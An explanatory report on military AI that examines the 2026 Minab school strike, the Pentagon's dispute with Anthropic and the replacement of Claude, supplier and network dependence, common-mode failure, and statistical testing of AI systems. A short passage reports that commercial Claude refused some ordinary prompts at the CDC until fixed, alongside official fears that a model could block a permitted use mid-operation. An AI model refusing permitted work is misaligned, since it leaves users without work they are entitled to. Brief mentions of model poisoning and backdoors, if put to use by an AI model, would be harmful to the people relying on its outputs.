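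Kaine asks why the Pentagon ignored the analyst. If the Los Angeles Times is right, the people choosing targets may never have seen the analyst's note. That would be a failure to pass information between two systems, much like the missing friend-or-foe codes in the Tornado case, and telling commanders to listen to their analysts would not fix it.

Bypassing warnings, as commanders reportedly did, is harder to excuse. CNN's three sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed their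 account. If their account is right, people who could have stopped the strike knew that the intelligence was old. They may not have known that the building was a school, because an alert about a record's age does not show what has changed.

American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is not publicly known whether Central Command skipped it. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation.

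### The strike

The provincial governor said the school was hit at around 10:45, about an hour into the bombing of Iran. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father, told The Washington Post that he got a call asking parents to collect their children, arrived at about 11:20, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He said he heard two more blasts within seconds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* also reports three missiles in rapid succession, and says between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

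The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Eight munitions experts reviewed video that appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump nevertheless said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible.

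Accounts of the intended target differ. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the list, and did not know whether the missile had missed it. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This supports the first account. The missile's guidance apparently worked, so greater precision would not have saved anyone in the building.

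### The death toll

Minab's prosecutor gives a final count of 156 dead. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Other totals are higher:

| Who counted | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 pupils | Crust News |
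| UN mission | 157, including 123 children | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168, most of them children | Gulf News |
| Iranian officials | More than 175 | Stewart and Ali |
| Iranian state media | 182: 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |

State media's figure of 168 appears in one report as the total and in another as the number of children. If it was the total, adding 14 adults to it would have counted them twice and produced the figure of 182. The two lowest figures are probably the best, because the prosecutor's count is itemised and the UN mission reached almost the same number. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) matched several names on published lists with labels on body bags and caskets, which gives some independent support for the identities of the dead.

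### Testing the reported causes

One way to test whether a cause was necessary is to imagine removing it while leaving everything else unchanged. If the strike would still have happened, the cause was not necessary. More than one cause can be necessary. The last column of the table shows whether the same fault could have led to the strike in a force without AI.

| Reported cause | Would the strike have happened without it? | Could it have led to the strike without AI? |
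|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date database entry | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Databases that were not linked | Probably not, if someone had acted on the 2019 note | Yes |
| Bypassed warnings | Probably not, if the recheck had used a current image | Yes |
| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | Unknown | Yes |
| Pace of targeting | Unknown | Yes, but AI made the pace easier to reach |
| Reliance on Maven | Unknown | No |

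The old entry is the clearest cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to military experts, a target identified as a school would have come off the list. AI did not create the error, because the wall went up before Project Maven existed. American forces have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1991 they bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some of their target data was 10 or 20 years old.

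Linking the databases would probably have helped, but someone would still have had to read the note and change the entry. Rechecking the site before the war had a better chance of working, because a current satellite image or an internet search could have revealed the school. The earlier reviews are a reason for caution, though, because reviewers who compare a target with the same old record will confirm it every time, however many of them there are. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target, according to Military Times, but a "yes" would mean little unless they also knew what that person had checked it against.

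The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff before the war. Human Rights Watch says that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources, having teams advise on the civilian environment, and confirming that each target was lawful before approving it. An adviser looking for civilians might well have asked why a naval building had a playground, so the cuts removed a chance to catch the mistake. It is impossible to say how good a chance, because there is no public evidence that such a team would have examined this target, and the wrong entry had survived for years before the cuts.

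Staff could have checked the school weeks earlier because it was a fixed site, so the pace of the first day is a weaker excuse than it seems. If the opening list had 1,000 targets, and an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare each one with a recent image and search for it online, the whole list would take 500 hours, or about two days for 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts. Even at two hours per target, they would need just over eight days. The Israeli army says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their target lists. Hundreds of late additions made checking harder, but commanders could have struck the freshly checked targets first.

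Maven helped staff process a long list of targets on the first day, and that pace may have made the mistaken strike on the school much deadlier, even if it did not cause it. A slower campaign working from the same list might still have hit the school a day or a week later, with the database still wrong. But the children would probably have been at home by then, because the school was already calling parents on the morning of the strike.

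### What staff expected Maven to do

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. This is the most important claim about AI in the case because it describes how software can contribute to a bad strike without making an error. Staff who believe the software checks the age of its data have a reason to stop checking it themselves, and they would see no difference between a target that had passed such a check and one that nobody had checked.

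This belief could have caused the strike only if staff skipped a check they would otherwise have made, and that check would have revealed the school. Neither is publicly established. The claim also fits poorly with CNN's account, in which senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence. If commanders were ignoring the alerts they had, one more from Maven might not have changed anything.

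Both accounts could still be true of different people. Commanders may have known in general that much of the target data was old, while the staff preparing individual strikes assumed that the software would flag the worst cases. Each group could then have believed that another part of the system had dealt with the problem. Interviews with the staff could show whether this happened. The Pentagon's investigators have conducted interviews, but Central Command has shared them with only a handful of officers.

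Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. This is a fair account of who made the original error, since the DIA's database was wrong about the school and Palantir does not maintain it. It is less persuasive as a defence of the product. Software that combines many databases on one map can make an old record look as trustworthy as a new one, and the company that designs the map is well placed to show the difference.

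Palantir added checks to Maven after the strike, and by November it was promoting its work on civilian protection, the subject of TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A simple rule could guard against stale data without AI by holding back every target whose latest image is more than a year old until somebody looks at a new one. According to The Decoder, the imagery used for the school was seven years old, so the rule would have held back that target. The rule would work only if commanders could not dismiss the hold as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier alerts.

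### The dispute over blame

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti, citing former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. People had missed changes in the satellite images and publicly available information about the school, while software can compare images pixel by pixel and search far more documents.

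This is a good argument that AI could have helped, but a weaker one that AI played no part. According to Albergotti, reviewers sent a target for automated image comparison only if they had already noticed something odd, so the software could not have found the new wall if nobody had sent it the site. A language model's summary of the DIA's entry would have repeated that the building was military. Albergotti also wrote less than three weeks after the strike, when investigators reportedly did not yet understand how the bad information had been passed on.

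Sources also disagree about what Maven did with this target. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against concluding that AI was involved, because the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and the site was probably already on a list. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers created the coordinates from DIA data. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Even if the school was already on an old list, Maven's ranking could have moved it to the top of a new one. Maven's logs should show whether that happened.

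The best evidence that AI contributed is a second-hand description of the Pentagon's findings. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. This account deserves more weight than the statements from March, because investigators had by then interviewed people involved in the strike. But "overreliance" could mean any of three problems, each with a different remedy: staff trusted Maven's ranking, expected Maven to check the data, or used it to approve more targets than they could review.

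Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also warned Albergotti about the risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". An army that has let its targeting staff decline has more reason to rely on software, and fewer people able to notice when the software is using a bad record.

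According to Crust News, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Human Rights Watch had argued in March that relying on outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The State Department said it gave the UN findings no credibility because the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. That reason concerns the institution and does not address the evidence. Neither the mission's finding nor Human Rights Watch's argument depends on AI having caused the strike, because an attacker has the same duty to verify a target whatever software it uses.

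### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. CNN's sources suspected damage control and pointed out that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike like this. The official replied that the inquiry had replaced that review, while the sources said both could have been done at the same time.

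The delay does practical as well as political harm. The interviews could have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid the same mistake, but few of them could see the results. If the inquiry found that staff had misunderstood what Maven checks, every headquarters that uses Maven needed to know that in April.

In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, more than two dozen senators demanded its findings within a week. Bloomberg reported in October that the report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Democrats won control of Congress in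 those elections and have promised to investigate Hegseth's handling of the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026).

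## Dependence on suppliers, networks and shared models

A force can lose the use of an AI system even when the system makes no mistakes. A supplier or a government can withdraw it, an update can change how it behaves, or a broken network link can cut users off from it. When several systems run on the same model, a single flaw can cause errors in all of them at once.

### The dispute over Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was still the only model there in February 2026, while those of OpenAI, Google and xAI ran only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

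Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

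On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that this second threat implied the company was essential to national security.

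Amodei refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day with Claude still in Maven. Early in March the Pentagon made the designation formal and told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that within a month the Pentagon told them they could disregard that instruction for now.

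The courts have split. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

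### Whether a supplier should be able to restrict use

The Pentagon objected partly on principle, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

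A senior official also raised a practical objection, telling Axios in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the two prohibited areas had large grey zones. The official said the Pentagon could not negotiate each case with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block a use. The grey zones are real, because a contract that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" would raise the same doubts about the drone swarm and the scattered tanks as the Pentagon's own definitions do.

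The fear that Anthropic would block something in the middle of an operation is harder to support. The San Francisco court found that the limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude, and the government backed away from its claim that the company had a backdoor.

A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, even if no one at the company intervenes. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The military used a different version with fewer restrictions, but the case makes the appeals court's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" more plausible.

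Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that a rogue developer could "poison the model", according to Fortune (2026). Two of the appeals judges also focused on how unpredictable such models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. These are sensible worries about language models in general. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model, so replacing it with a competitor's would not remove them.

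Anthropic's best argument was that it knew Claude's weaknesses better than its customers did, and judged Claude too unreliable to kill without human control. A military can reasonably reply that it should test Claude's reliability and decide for itself. It can also buy from another supplier, as the San Francisco judge accepted. For commanders, a written limit known in advance is much less dangerous than a sudden refusal, because they can assign the prohibited task to another system or to people.

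In the end, the government withdrew Claude. Anthropic had offered to help with a transition, and Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat. A force that had planned only for a supplier to withdraw its model would not have been prepared for this.

### Replacing a model inside a working system

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that it was "simple to swap out the models". It is harder to rework everything people have built around the old model. Most of the details below come from a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026).

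| What has to change | What this meant for Claude |
|---|---|
| Security approval | One contractor expected recertification to take months. The head of another firm said 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one |
| Maven's software | Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks), so Palantir had to rebuild parts of it |
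| Tools that staff had made | Developers would lose the agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data |
| Users' habits | People had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look |

Some staff fell back on searching large datasets by hand in Excel, but an official called the change wasteful, and others delayed it, hoping the dispute would end.

Early estimates of how long the replacement would take were fairly good. In February, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cited sources who said it could take three months or longer to get a comparable tool back on the classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by 10 September, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had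 moved "months ago". The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products around the start of October, about seven months after the process began. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was in too many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both have a stake in how the change is judged, since Sankar's company sells Maven and Michael led the talks with Anthropic. In March, an IT contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the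 same question. The rival models may well have improved since then.

Even if Sankar is right, the Pentagon was replacing Claude under easy conditions, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had disappeared on the first day of the war. On 17 March its AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The 38 days of heavy bombing ended in early April, so most of Maven's users probably kept Claude through their busiest period and then had months to change. The Marine Corps moved sooner. One of its colonels said on 20 March that it would use Maven without Claude, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

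### More models, one platform

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements that raised the number of companies authorised to supply AI on its classified networks from one to eight. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some were still finalising their contracts. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He later said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

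Meanwhile, the Pentagon was committing itself more firmly to Maven, the platform through which many users reach these models. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. In a memo quoted by Bloomberg Government, he promised it "stable funding and resourcing". He also ordered its transfer from NGA to the Pentagon's chief AI office by 8 April, according to Defense One.

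A program that every combatant command uses in war should not depend on temporary funding, and permanent status makes it easier to pay for training and repairs. But it also makes Palantir harder to replace. The May agreements were partly meant to prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer becomes too dependent on one company, according to The Washington Times (2026). Sankar says that people who build applications on Palantir's software can choose and switch models. This reduces their dependence on any one model developer, but if they can switch easily only inside Maven, they have another reason to stay with it.

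### When a new version behaves differently

A force can also lose a model it knows when an update changes how the model behaves. Developers make a new version by training the existing model further or by training another from the start, and either can cause changes that nobody intended. An old version might have written "probable" only when two reports agreed, while the new one uses the word after a single report. Both may score well in tests, but an officer who has learned to act on "probable" will now act on weaker evidence. Other software can also fail if it expects dates or coordinates in the old format.

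A new version can be more accurate and still let more mistakes through. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 1,000 labels wrong. Its users know its weak spots and catch 40 of those mistakes, so 10 get past them. The new version fixes 40 of the old mistakes but makes 20 new ones elsewhere, which leaves 30. Users still catch 8 of the remaining 10 familiar mistakes, but only 4 of the 20 unfamiliar ones:

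| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels per 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Caught by users | 40 | 12 |
| Missed by users | 10 | 18 |

The numbers are invented, but Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, expected a similar problem from replacing Claude. She told Scientific American that people would check for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most experienced users may have to relearn the most.

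How much users have to relearn when they switch models depends on how different the models are. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Someone who switches from a model at one end of that range to one at the other needs to be much more, or much less, suspicious of its answers. Models used for military tasks usually have documents to work from, so they should give fewer false answers, but the differences between models could still be large.

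Users of commercial chatbots sometimes get a new version without asking. This is less of a danger on a classified network if, as with Claude, the developer cannot access the model once it is installed. The Pentagon can then choose when to install an update and can keep the old version for comparison. But its rule to field new models within 30 days of release leaves users little time to discover what has changed.

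### When the network fails

What a force loses in a network failure depends on where its AI runs:

| Where the AI runs | Typical job | What stops without a link | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant data centre | Summarising reports, combining data from many sensors | The whole service, for everyone who is cut off | Nothing, unless users have a local copy |
| Server in a headquarters or vehicle | Detecting objects in local video, showing a stored map | New data from elsewhere | Work on local data and increasingly old information |
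| The weapon | Navigation and terminal guidance | New orders, including an order to abort | Guidance to the target |

A model's size largely determines where it can run. A small model that detects vehicles might contain 10 million adjustable numbers. At one byte each, they take up 10 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap computer in a drone. A large language model with a trillion such numbers would need a terabyte, along with far more processors and power than a small drone can carry. Smaller language models can run on a server in a vehicle, but they are usually somewhat less capable.

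A supplier may also decide where its model runs. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI's chief executive said that in classified settings the company's tools would run only on cloud networks, not on edge servers, which are computers close to the user. This makes it harder to put the model inside an autonomous weapon, and it means a unit without a connection cannot use the model.

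On 24 July 2025, Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service had failed along the entire front. Units flew combat missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance. SpaceX attributed the outage to a failure in the internal software that runs its core network.

The software behind the whole Starlink network failed, apparently without any action by Russia, and Starlink's resistance to jamming gave no protection against this kind of failure. The outage did not stop every drone, because pilots near the front can fly small ones by direct radio or through a fibre-optic cable. But a headquarters that relied on Starlink for its video would have been unable to see what those drones were doing.

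An AI targeting system can make such an outage harder to notice if it keeps displaying the last data it received without showing how old they are.

### Common-mode failure

The Starlink outage was a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause. AI models create more opportunities for such failures because developers can easily copy one model into many products.

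Suppose a headquarters has three ways to check whether a vehicle is a missile launcher: software on a drone, a program that searches satellite images, and a third program that reviews proposed targets. Each is wrong in 5 percent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent of cases.

That is about one case in 8,000, so an officer who sees all three agree has good reason to trust them. Now suppose that all three use the same vision model, and that it mistakes a certain kind of bus for a launcher. If such buses appear in 2 percent of cases, all three systems are wrong together in at least one case in 50, which is 160 times as often.

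Each system can still have an overall error rate of 5 percent, so testing them one at a time would not reveal any difference. If c is the share of cases in which the shared flaw appears, and q is the chance that a system errs independently in the remaining cases, then

chance that all three fail = c + (1 − c) × q³

The next table keeps each system's error rate at 5 percent and changes only how much of it comes from the shared flaw.

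| Share of each system's errors due to the shared flaw | Cases where the flaw appears | Cases where all three fail | Compared with independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 5 times |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.51% | 41 times |
| 40% | 2% | 2.0% | 160 times |
| All | 5% | 5% | 400 times |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of having three systems. If a tenth of their errors come from a shared flaw, they fail together 41 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding more systems with the same flaw does not help, because even eight of them would all be wrong whenever one of those buses appeared. An enemy who learned of the flaw could trigger it far more often than 2 percent of the time.

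### How independent the eight suppliers are

Having eight suppliers does not mean having eight separate models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, which provide the computing that AI runs on. NVIDIA backs Reflection, so two of the suppliers are financially connected. SpaceX owns both xAI and Starlink, so a dispute with it could threaten a language model and a satellite network at the same time. Sankar's list of the models the Pentagon was using in October consisted of models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron.

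The list still protects well against another dispute like the one with Anthropic. If one company leaves, or the government bans it, another will already have access to the classified networks. An open-weight model is especially useful because anyone can download and run a copy that its developer cannot take back. But unless staff have already tried their workflows on a second model, they will face much of the same rebuilding that followed the loss of Claude.

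The list gives much less protection against wrong answers. Users generally pick one model for each application, so the others do not check its answers unless someone arranges it. Even if several models examine the same target, they may make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text, often with similar methods. They may also all receive the same bad data, such as the old database entry for the school in Minab.

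More models also mean more work for testers. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had not expanded its testing capacity to keep up. If four developers each released a new version every three months, testers would have a new one to examine about every three weeks.

Testers could measure whether two models make independent mistakes by giving both the same 1,000 questions with known answers. If each model got 50 wrong and their mistakes were independent, they would share only two or three on average, and the second model would catch 47 or 48 of the first one's mistakes. If they shared 20, the second would catch only 30. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a comparison for the models on its classified networks.

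## What testing can and cannot show

A single failed test proves that an AI system can go wrong, but showing that it rarely does takes many successful tests. Even then, the results apply only to conditions like those tested.

### The sequence of tests

Armed forces usually test systems in two phases. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), developmental testing aims to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements, and operational testing that it does its intended job. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. A US Air Force system that fails operational testing goes back to its developers, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

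For an AI system, the work breaks down into five stages:

| Stage | What testers do | Failures they can find | Failures they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Run the model on labelled images that developers kept out of training | Wrong labels on familiar kinds of image | Anything missing from the collection, such as a new camouflage net |
| Simulation | Let the software fly or fight in a virtual world, often thousands of times | Bad decisions in rare or dangerous situations | Effects that the simulator's builders left out or got wrong |
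| Integrated system | Connect the model to real sensors, radios and other software | Overheating, delays, mismatched data | Mistakes by busy or poorly trained users |
| Operational testing | Have ordinary users carry out realistic missions against a mock enemy | Overload, confusion, misplaced trust | Rare failures and new enemy methods |
| After fielding | Record how the system performs in service | Changes in terrain, data or enemy behaviour | Errors that nobody notices |

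A fault can get through several stages if nobody tests for the condition that exposes it. Patriot's clock error would have appeared only in a test that ran for many hours, and the missing friend-or-foe codes only in a test of the battery as its crew had set it up. No test of Maven's models would have found the old database entry for the Minab school, because the error was not in the models.

Testing on held-out data is the cheapest stage, but the scores start to overstate accuracy if developers keep using the same images. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 90 percent of images right in the long run, and test them on the same 1,000 images. Luck will spread the scores by about a percentage point either way, and the best of the 20 will typically score almost 92 percent. Developers who pick that version and publish its score will overstate its accuracy. To estimate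 it fairly, they need a second set of images that played no part in the choice.

The National Academies found that the traditional split between the two phases does not work for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data, so developers have to keep retraining and retesting them. To do this, a force must notice when a model's behaviour has changed, save the sensor data that caused the change, send it back to the developers, and test the new version on both the old conditions and the new ones. Front-line units may lack the network capacity to send that much data, so some would need their own computers and staff who can retrain models in the field.

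Some self-driving car developers record data mainly when the AI and the driver disagree, so they know where to look for mistakes. A headquarters could do the same by saving every case in which an analyst rejects the AI's label, but it would miss the cases where the analyst accepted a wrong one. If a force discovers only one in ten of its mistaken strikes, three known mistakes mean about 30 in all.

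### How many trials are enough

Suppose a commander will accept a system only if it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The testers want so many trials that a system right at the limit, with p = 0.001, would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through all of them:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

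About 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other failure rates, dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of failure-free trials needed.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
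| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Good systems can also fail to meet the requirement. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a tenth of the failure rate the commander would accept, but it would still have about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. A drone camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same truck on the same road, they amount to little more than one trial.

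Even 3,000 independent trials provide little evidence about conditions that were rare among them. Suppose only 30 took place in snow, and the model fails in one snow scene out of 20. It would still have a 21 percent chance of passing all 30. A force that then fought in snow would see a failure rate of 5 percent, 50 times the limit it believed it had confirmed. Thirty snow trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 10 percent.

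An enemy can also change the conditions after testing ends. Excalibur's hit rate in Ukraine collapsed within months, so the average for all shells fired would have been a poor guide to whether the next one would hit.

### Combinations of conditions

A failure may also depend on several conditions at once. If there are ten conditions and each has three settings, as when weather is clear, rainy or snowy, there are 59,049 combinations. Testing every combination would take more than 160 years at one live test a day. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI systems.

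Testers can manage with far fewer if they assume that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. They then need to try every pair of settings at least once, and a single test covers many pairs. With four conditions, for example, there are 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough:

| Test | Weather | Ground | Light | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Open field | Day | Uncovered |
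| 2 | Clear | Forest | Dusk | Under a net |
| 3 | Clear | Town | Night | Beside a decoy |
| 4 | Rain | Open field | Dusk | Beside a decoy |
| 5 | Rain | Forest | Night | Uncovered |
| 6 | Rain | Town | Day | Under a net |
| 7 | Snow | Open field | Night | Under a net |
| 8 | Snow | Forest | Day | Beside a decoy |
| 9 | Snow | Town | Dusk | Uncovered |

Any two settings from different columns appear together in exactly one row. Snow and night, for instance, meet in test 7.

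The saving grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, for a total of 405. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, and about 15 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all. At one test a day, that takes about two weeks.

The design can miss a failure that needs three settings at once. In the nine tests above, snow appears with forest, snow with a net, and forest with a net, but no test has a netted vehicle in a snowy forest. With ten conditions, there are 3,240 combinations of three settings. Each test covers 120, so 15 tests cover at most 1,800, leaving at least 44 percent untested. Covering all of them takes several dozen tests, which may be worth doing for a weapon.

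The design also works best for failures that happen every time. A model that fails in only 5 percent of cases when snow and darkness coincide will probably pass a single test of that pair. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each of 15 tests, testers would have to run each one about 300 times, or 4,500 trials in all. Doing the same for all 59,049 combinations would take more than 17 million trials, which is possible in a simulator but not on a range.

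No test design can cover a condition that isn't on the list. If nobody thinks to include smoke, none of the 59,049 combinations will contain it.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well, so a system that was ready when a force deployed it can become what Browne and Bailey call "un-ready". They estimate that building statistical confidence in an AI system may take thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and a force that updates its models often will have to decide how much of that testing to repeat.

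Suppose the old version of a model passed 3,000 trials without a failure, and testers have time for only 100 trials of the new version. If the update changed nothing important, the old trials still count, and the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. If it changed everything, only the new trials count, and 100 without a failure would show just that the rate is below about 3 percent. The real effect of the update is probably between these extremes, but there is no general formula for working out where, because small changes to a model can have large effects on particular images.

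Much of this problem is easy to solve for a model that only labels images. Testers can keep the old images and run each new version on all of them overnight. They will find out whether it mislabels any that an earlier version labeled correctly, but they still need new images to learn what else has changed.

Recordings are much less useful for software that flies an aircraft. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the sensors would detect, and the recorded opponent can't react to the turn. Testers then have to use a simulator or fly again. The Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of release, and completing 3,000 fresh trials in that time would require 100 a day.

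### The X-62A trials

The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, gives a rare public view of how AI moves from simulation to flight. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had first run simulated dogfights (close-range air battles), in which an AI agent beat a human pilot 5–0. But according to The Washington Times (2024), the agent had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The score therefore measured a different task from the one the AI would face in the air.

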